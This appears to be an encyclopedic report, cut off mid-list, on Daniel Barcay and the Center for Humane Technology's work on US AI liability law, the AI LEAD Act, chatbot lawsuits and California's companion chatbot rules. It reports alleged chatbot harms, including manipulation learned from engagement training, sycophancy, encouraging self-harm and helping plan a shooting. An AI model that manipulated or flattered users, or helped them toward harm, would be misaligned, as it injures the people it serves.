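# Daniel Barcay and the Center for Humane Technology on US state and federal AI legislation

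## Who Barcay is and how his organisation works with lawmakers

Daniel Barcay is a software engineer and technology executive who became executive director of the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a US nonprofit, in 2024. He also co-hosts its podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*. CHT became known for criticizing social media, but since 2023 it has focused much of its work on artificial intelligence. It has taken positions on some of the most disputed questions in American AI law: whether AI companies should pay for the harm their products do, how they may design companion chatbots, and whether the federal government should stop states from writing their own AI laws.

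### From Google Earth to the Center for Humane Technology

Barcay graduated from Pomona College in 2006 with a degree in computer science and began his career at Google. There, according to the Center for Humane Technology's biography page, *Daniel Barcay*, he helped build Google Earth and the location-sharing service Latitude, and did research in machine learning. He was then chief technology officer of Thiel Macro, an investment firm, where he worked on models to predict global markets, and later a vice-president at Planet Labs, a company that photographs the whole Earth by satellite every day. He joined CHT after a research fellowship at Antikythera, a programme on computing and geopolitics at the Berggruen Institute. None of these earlier posts was in law or government. The Org's directory entry, *Daniel Barcay*, dates his start as CHT's executive director to March 2024.

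Barcay appears to have since left the post of executive director. The Center for Humane Technology's page *Julie Guirado* lists Guirado, previously the chief operating officer, as executive director. Barcay's own page still gave him that title in April 2026, and neither page dates the change.

CHT grew out of the work of Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google. According to the World Economic Forum's profile *Tristan Harris*, he joined Time Well Spent, a movement against what he called the race for attention, in which apps compete to keep people looking for as long as possible. Harris co-founded CHT with Aza Raskin, a designer and technologist who also appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about social media. They attributed harm more to business incentives, which pushed designers towards features that kept people hooked, than to bad users or bad luck.

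The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) has applied that diagnosis to AI almost unchanged. *Areas of Work*, its account of its policy work, replaces the race for attention with a race to release ever more powerful models, in which competition makes even well-meaning companies less cautious. If that is right, asking companies to behave better will not do much, and the law has to change what is profitable. Most of CHT's proposals follow from this reasoning.

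The Center is a small organisation to be taking on the AI industry. ProPublica's *Center For Humane Technology*, a summary of its tax filings, lists 2024 revenue of $3.58 million and expenses of $6.33 million. Siviq, a site that compiles nonprofit filings, puts both at about $5.8 million in 2025.

### State law, federal law and preemption

In the United States, Congress and the state legislatures can often make law on the same subject. The states have a general power to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of their residents, and the law of injuries and defective products is mostly state law. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution grants it, but its power to regulate commerce between the states covers nearly any AI product sold nationally. Valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, and the displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption. Congress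 can preempt expressly, by stating in a statute that states may not regulate a given matter. Courts can also find implied preemption when nobody could obey both laws, when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one, or when federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state law. Congress can instead set minimum requirements and let states go further. Congress has passed no general AI statute, so much of the American law written specifically for AI comes from the states, and a preemption clause could displace it before any federal rule replaced it.

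### How CHT reaches lawmakers

CHT's best-documented contact with Congress came before Barcay arrived. In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues opened the AI Insight Forums, nine closed meetings meant to prepare the Senate for AI legislation. The roadmap that the Senate AI Working Group published the following year ends with lists of the participants. Harris and Raskin are listed for the first forum, on 13 September, with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and other heads of technology companies, but Barcay is not listed for any of the nine.

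Harris and Raskin used the forum to confront the industry as well as to address senators. A few days later, in the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023), they recounted their statements and how it felt to criticise Meta's language model in front of Zuckerberg. It is unclear how much the meeting could achieve. More than 65 senators came, according to Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023), but they could not ask questions, and the organisers kept the press out. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". Every guest raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government should regulate AI, but they then disagreed about how. In the Center's podcast episode *The Narrow Path* (2025), Raskin recalled a debate in which the people at the table were not really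 talking to each other.

No one from CHT appears on the lists for the other eight forums, including the sixth, on privacy and liability, in November 2023. Participants there said it might be hard to assign blame for harm when algorithms are opaque and when one company (the developer) builds a system that another (the deployer) offers to the public. CHT published its own liability framework the next year.

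Since then its work with lawmakers has been harder to trace to individuals. Camille Carlton, the policy director, steers its policy strategy, according to her Seton Hall Law speaker biography. CHT says it supports legislation and litigation, joins high-level discussions with lawmakers and consults for government institutions, but in its general accounts of this work it names no staff member who has testified or lobbied since 2023. Other people sometimes mention CHT to legislatures. Testimony to the Oregon Legislature from 2026, for example, cites a letter by clinicians and researchers concerned with children's wellbeing, which CHT and the advocacy group Common Sense Media had endorsed. CHT has also signed coalition letters against federal limits on state AI laws.

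The podcast is part of the same effort. According to her biography, Guirado connected CHT's public communications to its policy and litigation strategies in her previous job, and the episodes reflect that connection. The reading list for the episode *Echo Chambers of One*, in which Barcay interviewed two MIT researchers about companion chatbots, included a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI and an article on how legislators were responding.

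CHT is a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code, so it may not support or oppose any candidate for public office. It may support or oppose specific bills, as long as lobbying is not a "substantial part" of what it does. Because that phrase is vague, a charity can choose to follow a fixed scale instead. The scale lets it spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget for charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. If CHT has chosen the scale, its 2024 expenses would allow it about $466,000 a year. A charity using the scale may spend no more than a quarter of its allowance on urging the public to contact legislators. It can also influence bills through nonpartisan research, technical advice that a committee has requested in writing, and most litigation, none of which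 counts as lobbying.

### The AI Legislative Guide

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) wrote its 2026 *AI Legislative Guide* for legislators' offices and promises them ways of talking about AI that are free of industry influence. For each of five issues, the guide provides some polling, suggested talking points and a short list of measures.

| Issue | What CHT suggests legislators say | What CHT suggests they do |
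|---|---|---|
| The public's say over AI, including data centres | AI should develop with and for the public, and a handful of companies should not set the country's course | Heed public opinion; obtain technical analysis that does not come from the industry |
| Jobs | AI endangers the upward mobility on which the American Dream rests | Give tax breaks to firms that keep and retrain workers; fund apprenticeships; protect displaced workers' benefits |
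| Accountability | A company whose badly designed product damages lives should answer for it | State in law that AI is a product; place a duty of care on developers |
| Children and chatbots | Companies choose manipulative, human-like designs to keep people using the product | Set design standards; add safeguards for minors; require testing and licensed supervision where AI is used in therapy |
| Oversight of powerful systems | Companies cannot "grade their own homework"; cars must have brakes, airbags and seatbelts | Require testing before release; protect whistleblowers; develop independent audits |

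A duty of care is a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm. Classifying AI as a product would bring it under product liability law, which holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products.

CHT chose wording meant to appeal to both parties. Conservatives can talk about the American Dream and common-sense business practice, and progressives about trillion-dollar companies and displaced workers, while supporting the same measures. CHT uses polling for the same purpose, reporting that 77% of Americans worry about data centres raising their electricity bills, that 87% support testing AI for risks to children and families, and that most people think AI is moving too fast. Still, a large majority for "safety testing" is weak evidence of how many people would support a particular bill once they knew what it would cost and whom it would cover.

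CHT's talking points are somewhat at odds with each other. Under accountability, CHT suggests legislators assure voters that Americans do not need "vast, complicated regulation", only companies that take sensible precautions and answer for it when they don't. Two issues later, it recommends mandatory testing before release, standardised reporting and independent audits across the industry. These may be good ideas, but together they amount to a regulatory system that somebody would have to design and staff. CHT also warns that analysis supplied by industry reflects industry's interests, and a legislator might fairly apply the same caution to an advocacy group's talking points.

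CHT names no bill in the guide and does not discuss preemption, so a member of Congress could accept all five sections and still vote either way on whether states should be free to act on them. At the end of the guide, CHT states that, as a charity, it takes no side on candidates or parties, but it does not promise to stay neutral on legislation.

### Barcay's own view of governance

The guide is unsigned, like most of what CHT publishes on legislation, so it is evidence of CHT's positions, not of Barcay's in particular. Evidence of his own positions comes from what he has said on the podcast and elsewhere and from what he has signed. Harris and Raskin, not Barcay, made the 2023 appearances in the Senate.

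*The Narrow Path*, an episode the Center for Humane Technology (2025) released on 12 June 2025, gives the fullest statement of Barcay's general outlook. The guest was Sam Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who worries more than Barcay does about holding innovation back. Raskin opened by explaining the title. He said AI could create a dystopia by concentrating unprecedented power in a few states and companies, or it could cause chaos by spreading that power to everyone. The chaos would then make people more willing to accept the dystopia. On the narrow path between the two, power comes with matching responsibility at every level.

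Barcay worked through the idea using a thought experiment of Hammond's. Suppose everybody woke up one day with glasses that could see through walls and clothing. People might get used to life without privacy, or shield their homes and wear leaded underwear, or let the government confiscate the glasses for its own use. Barcay saw three dangers. If everyone keeps the glasses, burglars know which houses are empty. If only the state has them, it will abuse them. And if society simply adapts, it abandons norms that much of it is built on. He said CHT wanted a way to avoid all three.

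Barcay and Hammond disagreed about how much control people have over technological change. Hammond held that technologies come as package deals. Industrialisation, he argued, brought growth but also the bureaucracies and welfare states needed to cope with the damage. He thought human agency matters at certain moments but does not create the larger forces at work. Barcay replied that societies can manage such transitions "radically better or radically worse", which he said the idea of a package deal leaves out. He thought a chaotic transition "quite avoidable". Hammond answered that caution is also dangerous, since institutions often fail because an incumbent blocks a necessary change. He pointed to US drug approval, where the law requires long human trials and Congress may be slow to amend it even if computer models can one day predict a drug's effects reliably. Barcay quoted a line from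 Hammond's own writing, which said that utopian movements in times of rapid technological change usually end badly.

Barcay offered no examples of societies that deliberately steered a powerful technology, though his argument needs them. Hammond gave the closest example, international coordination over nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and thought that the few actors able to build superintelligence could in theory coordinate too. Hammond regards a single, unified superintelligence as an ideological aim rather than an inevitable one, and Barcay agreed. He added that people can choose to build AI "like tools and not like creatures", a phrase he credited to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier.

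Barcay was less definite about institutions. He liked the idea of using AI to improve government but worried about quickly putting a poorly understood technology into its most important functions, and he asked Hammond how to tell when it was ready. He did not say which level of government should make such decisions. Raskin brought up the proposal then before Congress to bar states from making their own AI rules. Hammond thought its supporters had misread the problem, because laws on health care, finance and education would slow AI's spread far more than laws about AI. He favoured loosening those laws and tightening oversight of the leading AI laboratories. Barcay did not comment on the proposal in that conversation.

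## Making AI companies liable for the harm their products cause

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) argues that a company that releases a chatbot early gains users and investors, while the people it injures bear most of the losses themselves. If liability law let those people recover their losses in court, careless design would become expensive, and the company would have a financial reason to test and redesign its products. *Policy in Action*, a short statement of CHT's argument, notes that American makers of physical products already face this kind of liability.

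Liability would spare Congress from having to predict every danger or tell engineers how to build a model, because a duty to take reasonable care also covers harms that nobody has thought of yet. The cost would fall mainly on the developer, who knows most about the system and can fix a fault once for everybody. A shop that licenses a chatbot cannot inspect how the developer trained it, and the shop's customers know even less.

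### The 2024 framework

CHT developed the idea in *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*, released in 2024. The framework is narrower than the slogan that AI is a product, because it covers only "inherently dangerous" systems. These are the most powerful general-purpose models and systems with high-risk uses such as hiring, lending, medical devices, critical infrastructure or influencing voters. Companionship is not among the listed uses, so the framework would probably cover a companion chatbot only if the chatbot ran on one of the most powerful models.

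Half of the framework provides remedies for harm. It legally treats the developer as a manufacturer and lets injured people and businesses sue if the product's design or warnings were unreasonably unsafe. A court would judge the design by weighing how likely and serious the harm was at the time of release against the burden of a safer design and any usefulness lost by adopting it. A chatbot that encourages a distressed user to self-harm might fail that test if a simple safeguard would have prevented it with little downside for everyone else. A developer that should have learned of a danger after release would have to make reasonable efforts to update or recall the product and to warn people.

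The other half is preventive. Developers would have to test their systems at least as strictly as NIST, the US standards agency, recommends in its AI Risk Management Framework. They would also have to reduce the risks they found, tell deployers about weaknesses and publish an "AI Data Sheet", which CHT modelled on the safety sheets for hazardous chemicals. The sheet would list the system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

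In return, companies that met these requirements would get a rebuttable presumption that they had acted reasonably, so a court would assume it unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The benefit to companies is hard to gauge, because the plaintiff has to prove unreasonable design anyway. Companies would gain little from complying if courts treated the presumption as a formality, but if courts gave it great weight, a company with well-kept test records might defeat a deserving claim. The Center for Humane Technology calls the framework "light-touch", which describes its provisions for remedying harm better than those for preventing it.

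### The AI LEAD Act

On 29 September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937) in the US Senate. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause, including physical injury, financial loss and psychological harm. A claimant could rely on any of four grounds:

- **Careless design.** The developer did not take reasonable care over the design, and this caused the harm. The claimant must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable".
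- **Failure to warn.** The developer gave inadequate instructions or warnings about a risk that it knew of or should have foreseen.
- **Breach of an express warranty.** The product did not live up to a specific promise, and the claimant suffered harm as a result.
- **Strict liability.** The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it. The developer is liable even if it took all possible care.

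Developers would not have to warn users of "open and obvious" risks. For users under 18, however, a court would presume that a risk was not obvious unless the developer showed that it was.

A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it caused the harm by intentionally misusing the system, contrary to its intended use, or if it made a "substantial modification" to the system. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters the system's purpose, function or design. A change that only reduces risk does not count.

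Developers and deployers could not use their terms and conditions to waive users' rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability, and developers could not put such clauses in their contracts with deployers. Individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could all sue in federal court. That list does not include companies, although the heading of the liability section refers to harm to a "business or consumer". Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For children, the four years would not start before they turned 18. The Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could adopt stronger protections.

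Durbin and Hawley adopted the part of CHT's approach meant to remedy harm, but not the part meant to prevent it. In their one-page summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, they stress that the bill does not prescribe particular steps for developing AI.

| | CHT's framework | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | The most powerful models and listed high-risk uses | Almost any software that makes or assists predictions, recommendations or decisions |
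| Testing and public disclosure | Required | Not required |
| Value of complying with safety rules | A presumption that the company acted reasonably | A court may take it into account |
| Small businesses that deploy AI | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Dangers discovered after release | A duty to update, recall or warn | No separate duty |

Some of the wording is nevertheless very close. Both texts define a developer as a person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a system. CHT may have influenced the drafting, or both texts may have borrowed from an older one. In its unsigned statement, *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*, CHT does not claim to have helped draft the bill. It commends the two senators, calls the bill "an important step forward" and offers to keep working with them, but it is not among the twelve endorsers that the Senate Judiciary Committee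 names in *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.

The bill has made little progress. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King became cosponsors in March 2026, according to the bill tracker PRIA, whose page *AI LEAD Act* showed no votes as of August. Another tracker's page, Policy Soup's *AI LEAD Act*, listed the bill as being in the Judiciary Committee.

### How a claim would work

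Suppose a chain of health-food shops licenses a chatbot from an AI developer, gives it a friendly name and adds its product catalogue. The chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a supplement. A customer follows the advice, is hospitalized and sues both companies.

If the developer sold the chatbot for retailers to customise in this way, the shops have not substantially modified it. The court must dismiss the shops from the case if they ask, as long as the developer is also a party and able to pay. The customer must then prove one of the four grounds against the developer. She might show that a reasonable developer would have made the chatbot decline questions about doses, or that the developer had promised it was safe for health advice. The shops' terms of use cannot take away her right to sue.

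Suppose the shops had retrained the chatbot as a medical adviser, which the developer had neither allowed nor expected. That is a substantial modification, so the shops would be liable as a developer would be. The original developer would not be strictly liable if the modification alone caused the harm. It could still be liable for its own carelessness, for example if it had ignored a known fault that contributed to the bad advice. Each company would then be liable for its share.

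The shops fare worse if the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. Even if they changed nothing important, they may have to pay everything the developer would have owed. They can seek repayment from the developer, but a claim against a bankrupt company may be worth very little. CHT's framework would exempt a small shop from the duties of a deployer, while the Act could still hold it liable.

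### Garcia and Raine

Courts have begun to consider these questions without a new statute. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after becoming dependent on the company's chatbots. In Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, Garcia's lawyers list claims including wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Garcia alleged that the company had made its chatbots seem human, marketed them to children and failed to provide meaningful safeguards when her son expressed suicidal thoughts.

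Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued mainly that the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive what chatbots write, and that product liability law does not apply to a service or to intangible ideas. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* reproduces these arguments. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the alleged defect was in its design, not in the ideas or expressions within it, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*.

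Conway was more tentative about speech. She wrote that the court was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", according to Courthouse News, but she let the company invoke its users' First Amendment rights, as the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes the ruling as declining to decide the question. That is more accurate than Tech Justice Law's account, which goes further than her words by saying she concluded that chatbot output lacks the human intent needed for speech.

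A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a legal claim. Conway therefore did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the boy's death. The parties settled in January 2026, before trial, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may follow the ruling but do not have to.

According to its *Litigation Case Study*, CHT was an expert consultant to Garcia's lawyers. It taught them how the technology worked, researched the app's design and helped shape the argument that competition between AI companies had led to a dangerous product. In the *Statement from the Tech Justice Law Project*, which CHT published, CHT's policy director, Carlton, called the ruling "a tidal shift."

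The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, and the case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is still pending. They argue that ChatGPT is a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* that OpenAI answered that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions. OpenAI also calls ChatGPT a software-based service, not a product, in its court filings, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

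In early 2026 a San Francisco judge joined *Raine* with about a dozen similar suits for pretrial work. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that the cases would pause until they had a trial judge. In October lawyers expected four newly filed suits to join them, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). There is not yet a reported ruling in *Raine* on whether ChatGPT is a product or its output is speech. In its case study, CHT says only that *Garcia* paved the way for a suit against OpenAI, and it describes no role of its own in that suit.

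### The case against liability

Critics of broad liability say it would make AI too expensive and risky to build in the United States. The Fulcrum's *Who's Responsible When AI Causes Harm?* describes their argument that development would move to countries with weaker rules, leaving Americans with AI built under even less oversight. The White House's March 2026 policy framework also opposes open-ended liability and would not hold developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools. Under the AI LEAD Act, by contrast, a developer could be liable for misuse it should reasonably have foreseen.

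Small developers have the most to fear from an expensive lawsuit. CHT replies that unclear law already favours companies with large legal departments, and that clear rules would help everyone else. That is plausible, but CHT's framework exempts only small deployers. The Act is broader, covering almost any software that assists a decision, so a two-person company could face the same kinds of claim as OpenAI. The Fulcrum gives no cost estimate from either side. Limiting the Act to riskier systems, as CHT's framework does, would answer much of this objection.

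Causation is a harder problem. Suicide usually has several causes, and a vulnerable person may seek out a chatbot because of distress that began long before. But the law does not require the product to have been the only cause, and saved conversations can show in unusual detail what a chatbot told someone. CHT says its research for *Garcia* found similar dangers in other chatbots. Such evidence can help show that a harm was foreseeable, but it cannot establish what caused a particular death. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, raises another difficulty, which is identifying a defect "at the time of sale" in a system that keeps learning. CHT's proposed duty to deal with dangers after release suits such systems better than the Act's focus on the moment of sale.

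Barnes & Thornburg also question the fairness of applying the Act retroactively. The Act would cover any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm came earlier. Supporters can answer that families who have already lost children deserve compensation too, and that companies already owed duties under state law. But CHT's central argument is about incentives, and a new penalty cannot improve a product that a company designed years ago, so only the case for compensation supports this provision.

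Congress can do least about the free-speech objection, because a statute cannot override the First Amendment. FIRE, a free-speech group, argues in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades, and it calls Conway's analysis cursory. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two digital-rights groups, told the court that developers make expressive choices when they train a chatbot, according to Neowin's *The EFF's latest legal battle reveals a grim free speech fight*. If so, the chatbot's output contains human expression even though no person wrote the sentences.

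The best reply is Conway's distinction between design and ideas. It works well for a missing age check or a failure to interrupt a conversation about suicide, but less well when the alleged defect is that the chatbot was too affectionate or agreeable, because changing that design means changing what the chatbot says. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers the same argument in a federal case, in which a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University.

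The need for a new statute is also debatable. *Garcia* had already survived a motion to dismiss under existing law when CHT said in 2025 that consumers had "no clear path to accountability". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators in September 2026 that state injury law and federal consumer protection law could both reach AI companies, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He still urged Congress to adopt strict liability. Two weeks later, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, accusing it of making unfounded claims about safety. The main argument for a federal law is therefore that it would bring certainty sooner and give people in every state the same minimum rights.

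Members of Congress have also proposed extending liability beyond chatbots. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

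### Preventing harm before it reaches a court

Even a well-designed liability law has gaps. Damages cannot bring back a child who has died, and a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. Claimants also depend on evidence that the company mostly holds. These gaps are the best reason for the preventive half of CHT's framework, because deployers could learn about risks in advance from published test results, and courts could later use the results to help decide what the developer should have known.

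Under CHT's 2024 framework, developers would do their own testing. The framework does not require independent audits or protect whistleblowers. CHT expected liability to create demand for auditing services instead, but it later added an audit requirement and whistleblower protections in its *AI Legislative Guide*. Audits would make the framework's presumption easier to defend, because a company's legal protection would no longer depend on its own account of its tests.

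Whistleblowers can help injured people as well as regulators. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the attorneys general, in their October suits, rely partly on whistleblowers' warnings to argue that OpenAI should have known its products were dangerous. An outside claimant would struggle to prove that without help from someone inside the company.

CHT supports these measures, but not necessarily every bill that contains them. Neither the framework nor the guide takes a position on California's SB 1047 or SB 53, or on New York's RAISE Act, the best-known state legislation on the most powerful AI models.

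## Rules for companion chatbots

States have begun to write preventive rules for companion chatbots, which are AI systems that converse in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Some companies, such as Replika and Character.AI, built their products for companionship, but people also become attached to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. CHT wants the law to cover the design of these products as well as the harm they do.

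### A race for affection

Barcay hosted the podcast episode *Echo Chambers of One* on 15 May 2025 with the MIT researchers Pattie Maes and Pat Pataranutaporn. In the Center for Humane Technology's transcript, he argues that social media companies competed for attention and ended up promoting outrage. He says chatbot companies also want people to keep using their products, but because chatbots talk back, the competition has become a "race for our affection and even our intimacy". He describes companions that are always available and never need anything in return as "the pornography of human relationships".

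Barcay did not think companies had to intend manipulation for it to happen. Developers train models partly on signs of what people like, which can include how long they keep engaging with a reply. He feared that models trained this way would learn to manipulate people because it works. If he is right, a law against deliberate manipulation would miss much of the problem.

It was harder to settle how human a chatbot should seem. Maes said an AI should never refer to its own beliefs, goals or experiences, because it has none. Barcay suggested counting how often a model fakes an emotion, as when it calls a user's idea "really interesting". Pataranutaporn was less sure, since people enjoy fictional characters and can learn from them. In one of his studies, students who liked Elon Musk benefited from lessons with a virtual Musk, while those who disliked him did worse.

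Barcay also saw that better products might lose in the market. People may wish they wanted a companion that challenges them but still choose one that flatters them. That is a good argument for rules that bind every company, but Barcay did not propose any in the episode. He asked his guests what regulation they would favour, and Pataranutaporn replied that a researcher's job was to understand the problem and test alternatives.

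In its legislative guide, the Center for Humane Technology argues that chatbots seek "attachment and intimacy" as well as engagement. It recommends standards to limit sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), make companies handle data responsibly and restrict features that maximise minors' use. Barcay discussed the subject again with the sociologist Sherry Turkle and Justin McLeod, the head of the dating app Hinge, at a conference for therapists in April 2025. The unsigned notes to that episode, the Center for Humane Technology's *People are Lonelier than Ever. Enter AI* (2025), raise the question of what rules would avoid repeating past mistakes but do not report Barcay's answer.

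### Evidence on loneliness

The argument depends on the factual claims that companion chatbots can leave people worse off and that their design is a large part of the reason.

Maes and Pataranutaporn told Barcay about two studies they had designed with OpenAI. One covered about 40 million ChatGPT conversations and found that very few people treated the chatbot as a lover or closest friend. Maes expected the share to be much higher on services built for companionship. In the other, the researchers randomly assigned about 1,000 people to different ways of using ChatGPT, including text, a flirtatious voice and a more neutral voice. Short use was associated with less loneliness, but the benefit faded with longer use. The people who used ChatGPT most each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

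The researchers randomly assigned which kind of chatbot people used, but not how long they used it. Lonely people may use chatbots more, and Maes said cause and effect could run both ways. When Barcay asked what difference the chatbots' personalities had made, Pataranutaporn answered by talking about how long people used them. His answer fits a little awkwardly with an argument about design, although a warmer personality may be what keeps people talking.

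A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes a trial in which only participants who texted with a real person became significantly less lonely. Those who talked to a chatbot were about as lonely as those who kept a journal. This counts against the claim that chatbots cure loneliness, but it doesn't show that they do harm.

Legislators therefore have to act on incomplete evidence or wait. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) describes correlations with emotional and relational harm and growing agreement among scholars that engagement-maximising design is a concern, but it also warns that the policy solutions are untested. Meanwhile, Common Sense Media, which sponsored one of the California bills, told legislators that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions by May 2025 and that over half used them regularly.

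### What California's SB 243 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), on 13 October 2025. The law applies to "operators", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. A general-purpose chatbot may qualify, because the definition depends on whether the chatbot can meet social needs, not on how the company markets it. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, along with some video-game characters and smart speakers.

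An operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. It may not run a chatbot without maintaining a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and it must publish details of that protocol. The other duties depend on whether the operator knows that the user is a minor.

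Suppose a 15-year-old gives her real age when she signs up, then talks to a companion for seven hours without stopping. In the fifth hour she writes that she wants to hurt herself. The operator must:

1. tell her that she is talking to an AI;
2. remind her at least every three hours, so at least twice, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
3. refer her to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or text line, when she mentions self-harm.

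The law does not require the operator to end the conversation, alert her parents or bring in a human. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols, without identifying users. If the conversation took place in October 2026, her referral would be counted in the first report.

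Now suppose the operator sent no reminders and no referral, and the girl injured herself. SB 243 has a private right of action, which lets injured people sue under the law themselves. She could seek a court order, legal costs and the greater of her actual losses or $1,000 per violation. If a court counted three violations and her hospital bill was $20,000, she could seek the $20,000 rather than $3,000. She would first have to show that the violations caused her injury, and it may be hard to prove that a hotline number would have changed what she did.

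If the operator had not known her age, it would still have had to give her the referral, but not the reminders.

SB 243 requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit *visual* material for minors or directly telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Written sexual role-play could fall outside both restrictions. The rule is narrower than Newsom suggested when he wrote that operators must prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors.

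### How the bill lost some of its supporters

The bill was closer to CHT's argument in July 2025, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) analysed it.

| | July 2025 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable rewards and encouragement to use the chatbot more | Operators must take reasonable steps to prevent both | No rule |
| Outside audits | Regular independent audits, with a public summary | No requirement |
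| Notices that the chatbot is artificial | For everyone, at the start and every three hours | For anyone likely to be misled; for known minors, always, with reminders every three hours |
| Figures on suicide | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject | How often the operator referred users to crisis services |
| Sexual content for minors | No rule | Reasonable measures against some content |

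The rule on rewards came closest to Barcay's concern. It targeted tactics such as sending "I miss you" at unpredictable moments to draw back a user who has gone quiet. A notice that the chatbot is artificial does much less to address attachment, because a person can know a companion is software and still depend on it. The change to the figures also matters, because a count of how often chatbots raise suicide could reveal a fault in the product, while a count of referrals mostly measures how often the safeguard operated.

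Legislators made several of the changes on 4 September. Three days later Haworth (2025), in *SB 243 Remove Support*, withdrew the support of the advocacy group Tech Oversight California. Haworth objected to weaker protections, the exemptions for games and smart speakers, the loss of audits and the wait until 2027 for reports. Haworth also warned that operators could easily ignore duties that applied only when they had "actual knowledge" of a child's age. Neither the letter nor the list of recent amendments in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) mentions the rewards rule, so legislators may have dropped it earlier.

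*Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Common Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics also withdrew their support. The paediatricians feared that parents would think their children were protected when they were not. Several industry groups moved to back the weaker bill, which the head of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group, called "practical, targeted, and workable". Padilla replied to critics that no bill protects anybody until the legislature passes it and the governor signs it. Two people told Lima-Strong that the governor's office had been consulted on the late amendments.

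### The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed

Many of the groups that left SB 243 preferred AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025) lists what the bill covered:

- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating;
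- offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, or discouraging a child from getting help;
- encouraging a child to harm others or break the law;
- sexually explicit interactions;
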